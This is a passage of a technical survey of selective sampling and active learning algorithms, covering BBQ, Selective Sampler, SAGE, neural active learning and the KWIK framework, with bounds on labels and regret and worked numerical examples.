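The term 1/ε^(2/κ) comes from the skipped rounds and is often the largest. With κ = 1/2, d = 2, T = 100,000 and no margin below 1/2, the full bound is about 10,500, of which 9,700 comes from the skipped rounds. If the margins can be as small as 0.1, the same term is about six million. In *Better Algorithms for Selective Sampling*, Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi (2011) reduced the contribution of the requested rounds from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, but did not change the power of ε in the term for skipped rounds.

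A variant, Parametric BBQ, takes a target accuracy ε and a failure probability δ as inputs. It skips a label only when its limits on bias and noise together guarantee an error of at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate w·x is then within ε of Δ in every skipped round, and the number of labels is

O((d/ε²) ln(T/δ) ln(ln(T/δ)/ε)).

Apart from the logarithms, this bound is of order d/ε². With δ = 0.1, Parametric BBQ skips the label of the 100,000th input on an axis only if it already has about 210 labels on that axis for ε = 0.5, or about 5,200 for ε = 0.1. Making ε five times smaller therefore requires about 25 times as many labels. No algorithm can do much better, since Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also state a lower bound of order d/ε². The best earlier bound, by Strehl and Littman, was d³/ε⁴ up to logarithms. For d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the earlier bound gives 80,000 labels and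 the newer one 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

One advantage of Strehl and Littman's result is that it holds against an adaptive adversary, whereas the proofs for BBQ need an oblivious one. If the inputs are fixed in advance, so are the rounds in which BBQ requests a label, and the noise in the observed labels is independent. An adaptive adversary can choose the next input after seeing which way the noise has pushed the estimate, so the limit on noise no longer follows.

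### Comparing the margin with the confidence width

*Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel and colleagues, 2010) introduced Selective Sampler, which works against an adaptive adversary and also uses the labels it has received to decide when to request more. In this algorithm, A does not include the current input. Round t runs as follows.

1. The learner predicts the sign of w·x.
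2. It computes a confidence width θ from

   θ² = xᵀA⁻¹x × (1 + 4 Σ rᵢ + 36 ln(t/δ)),

   where the sum runs over the requested inputs and rᵢ is the statistic r of input i at the time of its request.
3. It requests the label if |w·x| ≤ θ.
4. If it requests, it first adjusts w so that w·x lies between −1 and 1, and then makes a least-squares update. If it doesn't request, it changes nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate w·x is within θ of Δ in every round from the third on. When this holds and |w·x| is greater than θ, w·x and Δ have the same sign, so the learner predicts what the best predictor would. The skipped rounds therefore add no regret.

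In the requested rounds, the sum of the squared errors grows only logarithmically with T. A wrong sign on an input with |Δ| > ε means a squared error of at least Δ², so it can't happen often. This leads to the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all T ≥ 3,

regret ≤ inf over ε > 0 of { εT_ε + (2 + 8 ln|A_T| + 144 ln(T/δ))/ε },

labels ≤ inf over ε > 0 of { T_ε + O((ln|A_T| ln(T/δ) + ln²|A_T|)/ε²) }.

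Here |A_T| is the determinant of A after T rounds, and T_ε also counts rounds with |Δ| exactly ε. Since ln|A_T| is at most of order d ln T, the second terms are of order (d ln T + ln(T/δ))/ε and d² ln²(T/δ)/ε². The label bound has d² where Parametric BBQ has d, and Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of d is necessary.

The label bound now also includes the count T_ε. When the learner requests a label, |Δ| is at most 2θ, so either the margin is small or θ is large. The determinant argument limits how often θ can be large, but the margin can be small in any number of rounds. For example, if all 100,000 inputs in a stream point in the same direction and have Δ = 0.01, Selective Sampler requests nearly every label, because its width is still about 0.075 at the end. Even a learner that always predicted the wrong sign would have a regret of only 1,000 on this stream. BBQ with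 κ = 1/2 requests 315 labels on the same stream.

The constants make the width very conservative. After 99 labels on the first axis, with δ = 0.05, θ is about 1.7 on that axis and 17 on the other, although Δ can't exceed 1. Even if all inputs lie on one axis and all labels agree, the learner requests about 340 labels before it first skips one. For T = 100,000, d = 2 and no margin below 1/2, the regret bound is about 4,500, but the label bound, with the constants from the proof, is about 390,000, which is more than the number of inputs.

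With i.i.d. inputs, the adversary no longer controls T_ε. Dekel and colleagues assume that the probability of a margin below ε is at most a constant times ε^α. If α = 1, for example when inputs are spread evenly around the boundary, the number of labels grows as T^(2/3) and the regret as T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. As α grows, the number of labels approaches ln² T. With N labels, the regret per round is of order N^(−(1+α)/2), which is the best possible rate in general. Selective Sampler achieves this rate without needing α as an input. Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi showed that BBQ also achieves it, but only if κ is chosen to suit α.

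### Several teachers

Labels often come from several people with different expertise. Dekel and colleagues model K teachers, each with an unknown vector uⱼ, so that teacher j gives the label +1 with probability (1 + uⱼ·x)/2. The size of uⱼ·x is the teacher's confidence on x, which the learner never observes directly. A teacher counts as confident on x if their confidence is within a tolerance τ of the highest, and the correct label is drawn at random based on the average of the confident teachers.

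Suppose three teachers have values 0.8, 0.7 and −0.1, and τ = 0.2. The first two are confident, their average is 0.75, and the correct label is +1 with probability 0.875. The learner doesn't need to see this label, because it estimates each teacher's vector from that teacher's own answers. But it also can't recognize a teacher who is consistently wrong. In this model, a teacher who answers consistently in a region is an expert there.

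The learner computes a least-squares estimate for each teacher and uses these to determine which teachers could belong to the confident group. It requests labels if including some subset of the borderline teachers in that group would reverse the prediction or bring the average margin within the confidence width. In one version, the learner then asks all K teachers, and in the other it asks only those it estimates to be confident.

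The bounds need a second count, T′_ε, for rounds where the average margin of the confident teachers is above ε but a change of ε in the individual margins could bring it below ε or reverse its sign. For the version that asks everyone,

regret ≤ inf over ε > 0 of { εT_ε + T′_ε + O(d² ln²(KT/δ)/ε²) },

labels ≤ K × inf over ε > 0 of { T_ε + T′_ε + O(d² ln²(KT/δ)/ε²) }.

In the more selective version, the last term of both bounds has an additional factor of K. However, the label bound weights each unstable round by the share of teachers involved, which helps when only a few teachers are experts on a typical input.

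### Experiments

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues first tested Parametric BBQ on data that fit the model, with 10,000 random inputs on the unit circle and labels from a noisy linear rule. The largest error stayed below the target ε, and the number of labels requested was proportional to 1/ε², as the theory predicts. The errors were much smaller than ε and hardly changed when ε did, so the method requested far more labels than it needed to meet the target.

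For real data, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore set ε to 1 and removed the dependence on t. The guarantee is not useful at this setting because an estimate within 1 of Δ can easily have the wrong sign. The tests therefore measure how well the familiarity statistic works as a heuristic. On 32,561 census records in random order, Parametric BBQ did slightly better than a least-squares version of the margin-based Perceptron rule, and random requests did worst. All three methods reached their best performance with less than 6% of the labels. On the Reuters stories from the earlier Perceptron test, they needed more than 35%, and the margin-based rule beat Parametric BBQ. The researchers suspect that familiarity is less useful for text because each story contains only a few of the 138,860 features, but did not test this.

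Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi compared BBQ with Selective Sampler. In some experiments, the original Selective Sampler requested every label for a long initial stretch, so they added a parameter α that scales θ². A smaller α reduces the number of requests but makes confident mistakes more likely. For a u of length 1, the part of the regret bound that covers skipped rounds contains a term that is about 2 when α = 1 and about 22,000 when α = 0.1.

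Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi first tested the methods on 10,000 artificial inputs with 100 dimensions, only two of which affected the label. When each method requested about 13.5% of the labels, BBQ was the most accurate and the modified Selective Sampler was much less accurate. On the most frequent Reuters category, the two performed about equally well, but a third method was better. On the census records, they used a Gaussian kernel, which lets a linear method learn curved boundaries by mapping the inputs into a space with infinitely many dimensions. BBQ was again the best, while the original Selective Sampler requested every label and no value of α made the modified one perform well. They attributed this to the term ln²|A_T| in the label bound, which grew faster than the number of rounds on these data. The results are all averages over random orderings, so the experiments don't test the algorithms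 against an adversary.

Dekel and colleagues tested the selective multiple-teacher version on search results from Microsoft Bing, where the task was to predict whether a web page was relevant to a search. Because they could not find a large enough dataset with real teachers, they trained 5 or 100 linear classifiers on different groups of searches, using half of the pages for each search, and had these classifiers label the remaining 119,507 pairs of search and page. They also replaced the factor 1 + 4 Σ rᵢ + 36 ln(t/δ) in the confidence width with a tunable multiple of ln(1 + t), because they expected the theoretical value to be too cautious.

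The algorithm came close to its lowest error rate when it asked each teacher only about 1% of the time. With five teachers, that is about 6,000 labels instead of almost 600,000. When the five teachers had separate areas of expertise, the best of them was wrong on 19.9% of the pairs, while the algorithm with τ = 0 was wrong on 15.5% to 15.7% over a wide range of request rates. It also beat a majority vote of all five. With 100 teachers, it did about as well as the majority vote, which needed every label from every teacher. The teachers were linear classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people whose judgments don't follow a linear rule.

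### When the linear rule is wrong

Both algorithms treat a direction as learned if it is a combination of directions they have already learned. This is justified only if the expected label is linear in the input. Suppose that inputs on each of two axes have an expected label of 0.6. A linear rule would then give an expected label of 0.85 on the diagonal between them, but inputs there always have the label −1. The adversary alternates between the axes for 10,000 rounds and presents only the diagonal in the remaining 90,000.

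With δ = 0.05, Selective Sampler requests about 1,370 labels on each axis. The confidence width is then about 0.6 in every direction, including the diagonal, where the learner has never seen an input. The learner's estimate there is about 0.85, so it wrongly predicts +1 without requesting the label. Because a skipped round changes neither w nor A, it makes the same mistake in all 90,000 rounds. Only the term ln(t/δ) can still widen θ, and it would take billions of rounds to trigger a request. The best linear classifier in hindsight makes about 5,000 mistakes on the whole stream.

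BBQ does somewhat better because its threshold t^(−κ) keeps falling. With κ = 1/2, it occasionally requests a label on the diagonal and corrects its prediction there after about 23,000 mistakes. But this correction also reverses its predictions on both axes, because no linear rule of this form fits all three directions.

After the first 10,000 rounds, the data are all consistent with the linear rule, so the learner can notice the problem only by requesting a label on the diagonal. The past data determine that label only if one assumes linearity. Taylor (2016) lists identifying such inductive ambiguity among eight research topics.

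A richer model can remove this failure. Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi note that, with a suitable kernel, the linear rule can approximate any continuous dependence of the label probabilities on the input. The census experiment shows how many labels this can require. It can also be slow, because the computing time per round grows with the square of the number of labels. The survey *Online Learning* also mentions this drawback of least-squares methods. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* goes beyond linear models by replacing least squares with a general regression method.

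The learner can also request labels at random. In *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022), the request probability is lower when plausible linear models agree less closely with the learner's past predictions, but it never reaches zero. The learner divides each observed gradient by this probability, as the label-efficient forecaster does with losses. The resulting bound on expected regret holds for any sequence of strongly convex losses, without assuming that the labels follow a linear rule. The theorem gives no limit on the number of labels requested.

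## Confidence-based requests for general model classes

The matrix formulas that BBQ and Selective Sampler use to measure confidence work only for linear models. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan, Sun and Wu replaced these formulas with a search through the model class. Their algorithm, SAGE, handles any number of labels and, in principle, any class that an online regression method can learn.

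An adversary still chooses every input. Each model in the class F gives every label a score, and a fixed link function converts the scores into probabilities. A model's margin on an input is the gap between its two highest probabilities. The true model f* generates the labels at random. The learner doesn't know f*, but f* must belong to F. The comparison predictor picks the most likely label under f*.

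### The request rule step by step

SAGE relies on an online regression oracle, a subroutine that receives labelled inputs one at a time and returns an updated model after each. On any sequence of examples, the oracle's total loss exceeds that of the best model in F by at most a known amount R. If the scores are probabilities, the loss is the squared error. R is then of order log N for a class of N models and d log T for linear models in d dimensions. Before the stream begins, the learner uses R to set a tolerance Ψ. Round t then runs as follows.

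1. The input xₜ arrives, and the learner predicts the most likely label under the oracle's current model fₜ.
2. The learner determines which models are still plausible. A model f is plausible if its squared distances from the learner's own past estimates, ‖f(xₛ) − fₛ(xₛ)‖², add up to at most Ψ over the rounds s with a request.
3. It computes the confidence width Δₜ(xₜ), which is the largest distance between f(xₜ) and fₜ(xₜ) for any plausible f. (In the previous section, Δ stood for the expected label.)
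4. It requests the label if the margin of fₜ on xₜ is at most 2γΔₜ(xₜ). The constant γ limits how fast the probabilities change with the scores, and it equals 1 if the scores are probabilities.
5. If it requests, it passes the input and its label to the oracle, which returns fₜ₊₁. Otherwise it keeps fₜ.

Suppose fₜ gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The margin is 0.3, so the learner requests the label if the width is 0.15 or more. With a width of 0.1, the top probability could be as low as 0.5 and the next as high as 0.4. Every plausible model then gives the first label the highest probability, so the learner skips the request.

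### Why skipped rounds add no regret

The skipped rounds are safe as long as f* is always among the plausible models. To see why it is, take two labels, −1 and +1, and let f(x) be the expected label under model f. In a round s with a request,

E[(fₛ(xₛ) − yₛ)² − (f*(xₛ) − yₛ)²] = (fₛ(xₛ) − f*(xₛ))².

The left side is the oracle's expected excess loss over f*. Because f* belongs to F, the oracle's guarantee limits the sum of the observed excess losses to R. Label noise can make the observed sum smaller than the expected one, but with high probability only by a limited amount, which Ψ accounts for. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between f* and the learner's past estimates add up to at most Ψ in every round, and f* is always plausible.

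The scores of f* on xₜ are therefore within Δₜ(xₜ) of those of fₜ, and each label's probability differs by at most γΔₜ(xₜ). So the predicted label's lead in probability over any other label is at most 2γΔₜ(xₜ) smaller under f* than under fₜ. In a skipped round, the lead under fₜ is larger than that, so the same label is also the most probable under f*. This holds even if the adversary doesn't fix the inputs in advance.

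The tolerance is very large in practice. For two labels, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance for noise alone makes Ψ at least 1,038. Suppose one model gives the label +1 a probability of 0.8 on every input and another gives it 0.2. Even if the learner's estimates match the first model exactly, it needs about 1,440 labels to rule out the second. By comparison, the majority of nine labels would identify the right model about 98% of the time.

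The argument also fails if f* is not in F. With a linear class, SAGE therefore has no guarantee in the example where Selective Sampler failed, in which a linear fit to the labels on two axes predicts the wrong label for the diagonal between them. If F instead allows a separate value for each of the three directions, labels on the axes don't restrict the value on the diagonal, so the width there stays large and SAGE requests the label. But if F allowed a separate value for every possible input, SAGE would have to request a label for every new input, because labels on other inputs wouldn't restrict its value.

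### Regret, labels and the eluder dimension

Let T_ε again be the number of rounds in which the margin of f* is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out logarithmic factors and the constants of the link function, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ inf over ε of { εT_ε + R/ε },

labels ≤ inf over ε of { T_ε + R × E(ε)/ε² }.

The new quantity E(ε) is the eluder dimension of F. It appears because the learner can request a label for an input with a margin above ε only if the width is also large, and the eluder dimension limits how often an adversary can find inputs with a large width.

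To define it at a scale β, consider a sequence of inputs x₁, …, xₘ such that for every xᵢ, some model f in F satisfies

|f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > β and (f(x₁) − f*(x₁))² + … + (f(xᵢ₋₁) − f*(xᵢ₋₁))² ≤ β².

In other words, f nearly matches f* on all the earlier inputs but differs from it on the next one. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence for any β above ε.

For example, suppose f* gives each of four possible inputs an expected label of −0.6. The class contains f* and four other models, each of which differs from f* on a different input, where its value is +0.6. The four inputs form a valid sequence in any order, because the model that differs from f* at the next input matches it on all the earlier ones. No input can appear twice, so the eluder dimension is 4 at any scale below 1.2. If the only alternative to f* were a model that equals +0.6 everywhere, the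 dimension would be 1.

Thresholds also have a large eluder dimension. For example, a class might have 100 thresholds at 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, with an expected label of −0.6 below the threshold and +0.6 at or above it. A valid sequence can take one input from each gap between neighbouring thresholds, approaching the true threshold first from below and then from above. The eluder dimension is 99, the maximum for 100 models. The first part of this sequence is the sorted stream from the first section, so the high dimension reflects a real need for labels.

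The regret bound for these thresholds depends only on R, which is of order log 100. The eluder dimension affects only the number of labels. In an earlier algorithm by Zhu and Nowak for i.i.d. inputs, a similar measure of complexity affects both the number of labels and the regret bound.

For linear models, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds then have the same order as those for Selective Sampler, including the extra factor of d in the label bound. The constants are again too large for the bounds to be useful on a stream of 100,000 inputs. With two labels, δ = 0.05 and margins of at least 0.6, the proof gives a regret bound of at least 13,800 and a label bound above 900,000, even if the eluder dimension is 1.

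If a request reveals only whether the prediction was right, the learner may have to predict a less likely label to find out more about it. The eluder dimension then also appears in the regret bound. Sekhari and colleagues remove it from that bound by letting the learner test a second label in the same round, without counting that label as a prediction.

### A lower bound, and fewer labels for i.i.d. inputs

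Sekhari and colleagues prove that the number of labels must depend on some measure of this kind. They use the star number, which has a stricter definition than the eluder dimension. It is the size of the largest set in which, for each input, some model differs from f* on that input and nearly matches it on all the others, including the later ones. In the example with four inputs, the star number is also 4. For thresholds it is 2, because a threshold that changes the label of one input also changes the labels of all inputs between it and the true threshold.

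Let s be the star number and ζ the margin. Any learner whose regret is at most of order ζT/s on every problem with margins of at least ζ/2 must request on the order of s/ζ² labels on some problem, because any of the s inputs could be the exception and checking each one takes about 1/ζ² noisy labels. For instance, for one class of √T models, any learner that requests fewer than √T labels has a regret of at least √T on some problem with a constant margin.

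The inputs in this proof are i.i.d., so a random order doesn't help with such classes. It does help with thresholds, whose star number is far below their eluder dimension. For i.i.d. inputs, Sekhari and colleagues replace the eluder dimension in the label bound with the disagreement coefficient. Let p be the probability that, on a random input, at least one model within root-mean-square distance β of f* differs from f* by more than ε. The coefficient is the largest value of pε²/β² over all input distributions and all β and ε above given minimums, or 1 if 1 is larger.

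For the 100 thresholds, the coefficient is at most 2, because a threshold close to the true one on average can change the labels only in a short stretch on one of its two sides. When each model has its own exceptional input, all of the models can be close to f* on average even though, for every input, some model disagrees with f*. With four equally likely inputs, the coefficient is then 4, so i.i.d. inputs bring no improvement.

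To obtain this bound, the learner divides the stream into epochs of doubling length and updates the set of plausible models only at the start of each. In the original version of SAGE, whether the learner requests a label depends on every earlier input. Here the set stays fixed within an epoch, so the inputs that trigger requests during that epoch are independent draws, and the learner can benefit from the regularity of the distribution. It still updates the oracle after every label, and the regret bound keeps the same form.

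### Imitating a noisy expert

In imitation learning, the learner makes a sequence of decisions, and each one affects what it sees next. There are T episodes of H steps each. At every step the learner observes a state, chooses an action and may ask an expert which action to take, but it never sees a reward. The expert's answer is random and is most likely to be the action that the expert's model rates best. The learner aims to do as well as a policy that always takes that action.

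Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem in which any learner that learns only from recorded demonstrations by a noisy expert needs on the order of 2ᴴ of them, even though the expert's margin is always above 1/4. For H = 20, that is about a million demonstrations.

Their interactive algorithm, RAVIOLI, applies SAGE's request rule separately at each step of the episode. If Rₕ is the oracle's regret for step h, then

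regret ≤ inf over ε of { H Σₕ T_ε,ₕ + (H/ε²) Σₕ Rₕ },

again up to logarithms and constants. In the bound on requests, each Rₕ is also multiplied by the eluder dimension of the models for that step. The adversary may change how actions lead to new states from one episode to the next.

The count T_ε,ₕ includes only states that the favoured policy would reach. This matters because an expert may be uncertain in situations it normally avoids, as a skilled driver might be in an unusual emergency. Until the learner first departs from the favoured actions, it visits the same states as the favoured policy. The first error in an episode therefore occurs in one of those states, and it can reduce the reward by up to H.

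Sekhari and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, a simulation in which the learner balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Each step scores one point, up to 500. They first trained a policy that reached 500. Under this policy, the cart's distance from the centre stayed between 0 and 2. They divided this range into one, two, three or five intervals and assigned one expert to each. Each expert followed the trained policy inside its interval and acted at random elsewhere. The learner's models were neural networks with one hidden layer of four neurons.

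With one expert, the learner improved more slowly than DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert at every step, but made far fewer requests. For the same number of requests, it outperformed a learner that queried noisy experts at every step, regardless of the number of experts. With one expert, but not with several, it also outperformed a learner that received the trained policy's actions without noise. MAMBA, which runs every expert in a copy of the simulation and follows the one with the highest reward, could not solve the task with two or more experts because no expert could solve it alone.

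Computing the exact confidence width would have been too slow, so in the experiment Sekhari and colleagues penalized implausible models instead of excluding them, with a fixed weight of 50 for up to three experts and 200 for five. A weight of 1 mostly led to poor performance, while larger weights gave results similar to one another. The results support the general approach, but the guarantee doesn't cover the penalized version.

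### Neural networks

The obstacles are more serious for larger networks. Finding the width requires maximizing over all plausible models in every round, which can be NP-hard for a non-convex class such as neural networks. SAGE also needs an oracle with a regret guarantee for the class, which is still an active area of research for neural networks. Sekhari and colleagues consider their algorithms computationally efficient only for simple classes such as linear functions.

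*Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (Awasthi, Dann and colleagues, 2021) avoids the search by approximating the network with a linear model. If a network is very wide, small changes to its weights change its output almost linearly. So the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, taken at their random starting values, can serve as a fixed feature vector for each input. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats two inputs.

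The learner fits these features by least squares, much as Selective Sampler does with the raw inputs. For each of the two labels, it adds the confidence width to the estimated probability, and it predicts the label with the higher total. It requests the true label if this total is within two widths of 1/2. For example, if the estimate is 0.7 and the width is 0.1, the total is 0.8, which is more than 0.2 above 1/2, so the learner does not request the label. If the width is 0.25, the total is 0.95, which is within 0.5 of 1/2, so it does.

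The guarantee requires i.i.d. inputs. As in the i.i.d. result for Selective Sampler, it also assumes that small margins are rare, and a larger α means that they are rarer. Let L be the log-determinant of the identity plus the kernel matrix, which measures the complexity of the kernel on the data, and let S measure how hard the true label probabilities are to express with the kernel. Leaving out logarithmic terms, with C = L(L + S²),

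regret is of order C^((α+1)/(α+2)) × T^(1/(α+2)),

labels are of order C^(α/(α+2)) × T^(2/(α+2)).

For α = 1 and T = 100,000, ignoring constants, C = 1 gives a regret of 46 with 2,154 labels, and C = 1,000 gives a regret of 4,642 with 21,544 labels. With C = 100,000, both figures equal the length of the stream, so the bounds are trivial. This can happen because S² can grow in proportion to T. In the linear case, S stays constant and L is of order d log T, so Awasthi and colleagues recover the rates for Selective Sampler.

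The width depends on S, which the learner doesn't know, so in a second algorithm the learner runs on the order of log² T copies with different guesses and eliminates those that turn out to be wrong. One of its tests needs no labels. If a copy's guess for S is large enough, its predictions are almost certainly right whenever it would skip a request. So if two copies would both skip the same input but predict different labels, at least one guess must be too small, and the learner discards the copy with the smaller guess. SAGE lacks this way of detecting overconfidence, but the test works only if some copies have a large enough guess for S. The second algorithm also requires α or a lower bound on it.

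Awasthi and colleagues describe their method as computationally efficient. It avoids a search through all networks, but as written it uses a matrix with a row and a column for each weight. A network with 100 inputs, width 1,000 and depth 3 has about 1.2 million weights, so the matrix would have about 1.4 trillion entries. The basic algorithm never trains the network's features, though an extension in the paper does.

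| Algorithm | Inputs | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Chosen by an adversary | Search through all plausible models in every round |
| SAGE with epochs | I.i.d. | The same kind of search |
| RAVIOLI | States that depend on the learner's actions, under rules an adversary can change | The same search at every step of every episode |
| Neural tangent kernel, S known | I.i.d. | Very large matrix, and S is rarely known |
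| Neural tangent kernel, S unknown | I.i.d. | Many copies to run, and α must be known |

*Improved Algorithms for Neural Active Learning* (Ban, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) improves the neural approach with a request rule for more than two classes. Its algorithm matches the best possible classifier in the long run if the margin never falls below a fixed value. Its regret measures use the average loss over a distribution, whereas SAGE's bound holds for arbitrary inputs. *Neural Active Learning Beyond Bandits* (Ban, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier methods can become less accurate and need more computation when there are many classes, and proposes an alternative. *Neural Active Learning Meets the Partial Monitoring Framework* (2024) describes this alternative as the state of the art at the time and says it can scale to more sophisticated networks, such as convolutional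 ones.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) addresses points whose two possible labels are almost equally likely. SAGE may request labels for nearly all of these points, since T_ε appears in full in its label bound. Zhu lets the learner abstain from uncertain predictions at a controlled penalty, so it no longer has to find out which label is better. The thesis presents an efficient algorithm that needs exponentially fewer labels without assuming low noise, and extends the result to neural networks. The guarantee is on excess error, which is how far a classifier's error rate exceeds the best achievable one. This is weaker than a regret bound for a stream that an adversary chooses.

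Even if the request rule took little computation, the learner would still have to update its model after every label. *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as the reason methods with guarantees for linear models don't carry over to deep networks, where each update takes an enormous amount of computation. The paper proposes a streaming algorithm that selects inputs in batches, so the network needs retraining only once per batch.

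## Requests when plausible hypotheses disagree

SAGE and the other confidence-based rules allow the learner some wrong predictions. A stricter standard lets the learner decline to answer but requires it to be right whenever it answers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized this standard as KWIK, an acronym of the paper's title.

They developed it for reinforcement learning, where an agent's decisions determine which data it sees. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly walks from a start to a goal along one of three paths. Each step has a known vector x and costs w·x, but the agent doesn't know w and sees only the costs of the steps it takes. Suppose it tries the middle path first, at a total cost of 13, and fits the weights (1, 1, 1) to the costs it saw. With these weights, each of the other paths would cost 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle path and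 never learns that the top path costs only 12. To avoid this, it needs to know which costs its data determine.

### The KWIK protocol

The learner is given a hypothesis class, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from the class and then chooses every input. Round t runs as follows.

1. An input x arrives.
2. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ or abstains with ⊥.
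3. If it predicts, ŷ must lie within ε of h*(x). A single violation makes the whole run a failure, and the learner sees no label.
4. If it outputs ⊥, it sees the label, which may be noisy.

A run may fail with probability at most δ, and the number of times the learner outputs ⊥ must stay below a bound that does not depend on the length of the stream. With noisy labels, h*(x) is the expected label, so the learner has to estimate a probability to within ε, whereas SAGE only has to find the most likely label.

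Balsubramani (2015) observes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that ⊥ is in effect a label request, so a bound on the number of ⊥ outputs also bounds label complexity. The random request rules don't meet the KWIK standard because they can err in any round where they don't request the label. Li and colleagues left open whether modified versions of these rules could meet it.

A KWIK learner for noiseless binary labels becomes an ordinary online learner if it guesses whenever it would output ⊥. The bound on its number of ⊥ outputs then also bounds its mistakes. Converting an ordinary learner into a KWIK learner can increase the bound exponentially. For rules of the form "all of these features are present", with n possible features, an ordinary learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. For n = 40, that is 41 mistakes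 compared with roughly a million labels.

### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite class of N hypotheses and noiseless labels, the enumeration algorithm is the CAL rule with ⊥ in place of a guess. The learner predicts when all hypotheses in the version space agree and otherwise outputs ⊥, so, like CAL, it is never wrong when it predicts. The label revealed after each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, because hypotheses that disagree can't both be right. After N − 1 removals only one hypothesis is left, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most N − 1 times.

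When the learner outputs ⊥, two hypotheses in the class fit all the past labels but disagree about the new input, so the past labels don't determine its label.

Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a bar that has n regular customers. One customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who is present and must predict whether there will be a fight. With 10 customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized the outcome for each group might have to output ⊥ for all of them. But there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration outputs ⊥ at most 89 times.

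Some infinite classes also allow a finite bound. Suppose the labels are exactly w·x for an unknown w in d dimensions. If the learner has seen the label 3 for (1, 1, 1) and the label 1 for (1, 0, 0), then the label of (0, 1, 1) must be 2, because every w that fits the data gives that value. The label of (0, 0, 1) could still be any number. The consistent hypotheses agree on a new input exactly when it is a linear combination of labelled inputs. The learner can check this by solving a system of equations, without listing any hypotheses. Each ⊥ adds an input that is linearly independent of the earlier labelled ones, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most d times.

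The learner may also be unsure what form the rule takes. Suppose it has seen the label 2 at x = 2 and the label 4 at x = 8. If the rule is the distance from x to an unknown point, that point must be 4, and the label at x = 1 is 3. If the rule is a straight line, the label there is 5/3. A learner that considered only one of these forms would predict with certainty. Li and colleagues run a separate learner for each form and output ⊥ if any learner does or if two of them disagree. For k forms, the number of ⊥ outputs is at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds plus k − 1, because each disagreement eliminates at least one form.

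### Noisy labels

A single noisy label can't rule out a hypothesis, so the learner needs repeated labels even in the simplest case. To estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, it outputs ⊥ for the first

(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

flips and predicts the observed frequency from then on. With δ = 0.05, this takes 185 labels for ε = 0.1 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01.

If the learner has two hypotheses about the probability of label 1, it requests a label by outputting ⊥ when their predictions differ by more than ε. It adds up each hypothesis's squared errors on these rounds, and after (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such rounds it drops the hypothesis with the larger total. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,276 labels. For N hypotheses, the bound on requests is of order (N/ε²) ln(N/δ).

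For linear models, noise raises the bound on label requests from d to Strehl and Littman's d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Parametric BBQ has a smaller bound, but it doesn't apply here because KWIK allows an adaptive adversary. Li and colleagues know of no general method for making a noiseless KWIK algorithm tolerate noise.

### The price of making no mistakes

Suppose 1,024 thresholds are possible and the labels are noiseless. The adversary presents inputs in increasing order, one between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, and labels each one 0. Each label eliminates only one threshold, so a learner that must never be wrong outputs ⊥ 1,023 times. A learner that sees every label and predicts with the majority of the remaining thresholds makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes.

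The gap is even wider for classes like Helmbold and Panizza's block experts, where no two hypotheses give the label 1 to the same input. A KWIK learner may need N − 1 labels for such a class, while an ordinary online learner makes only one mistake.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) therefore allows the learner up to k mistakes. In this model, the learner receives the true label after every round, including rounds where it makes a prediction instead of answering "don't know".

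When hypotheses disagree and one mistake is allowed, the learner should predict only if a wrong prediction would leave few of them. For 1,024 thresholds, it predicts with the majority if the minority has fewer than √1,024 = 32 hypotheses, and otherwise outputs ⊥. Before the mistake, each ⊥ eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most 31 times. The mistake leaves at most 31 hypotheses, and enumeration then outputs ⊥ at most 30 more times. The total is at most 61, compared with 1,023 if no mistakes are allowed. For a class of N hypotheses, the same argument gives a bound of 2√N.

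The learner can do better by adjusting the cutoff as it goes. Let F(t) be a number of hypotheses that it can handle if it has t costly rounds left, where a costly round is a ⊥ or a mistake, and one mistake is still allowed. If the minority has at most t hypotheses, it predicts with the majority. Should this be wrong, at most t hypotheses remain, and enumeration needs at most t − 1 more rounds. If the minority is larger, the learner outputs ⊥, and the label eliminates at least t + 1 hypotheses. Therefore

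F(t) = F(t − 1) + t + 1, with F(0) = 1,

which gives F(t) = (t + 1)(t + 2)/2. Since F(43) = 990 and F(44) = 1,035, the learner can handle 1,024 hypotheses with 44 costly rounds. The same calculation solves a well-known puzzle in which someone with two eggs has to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake.

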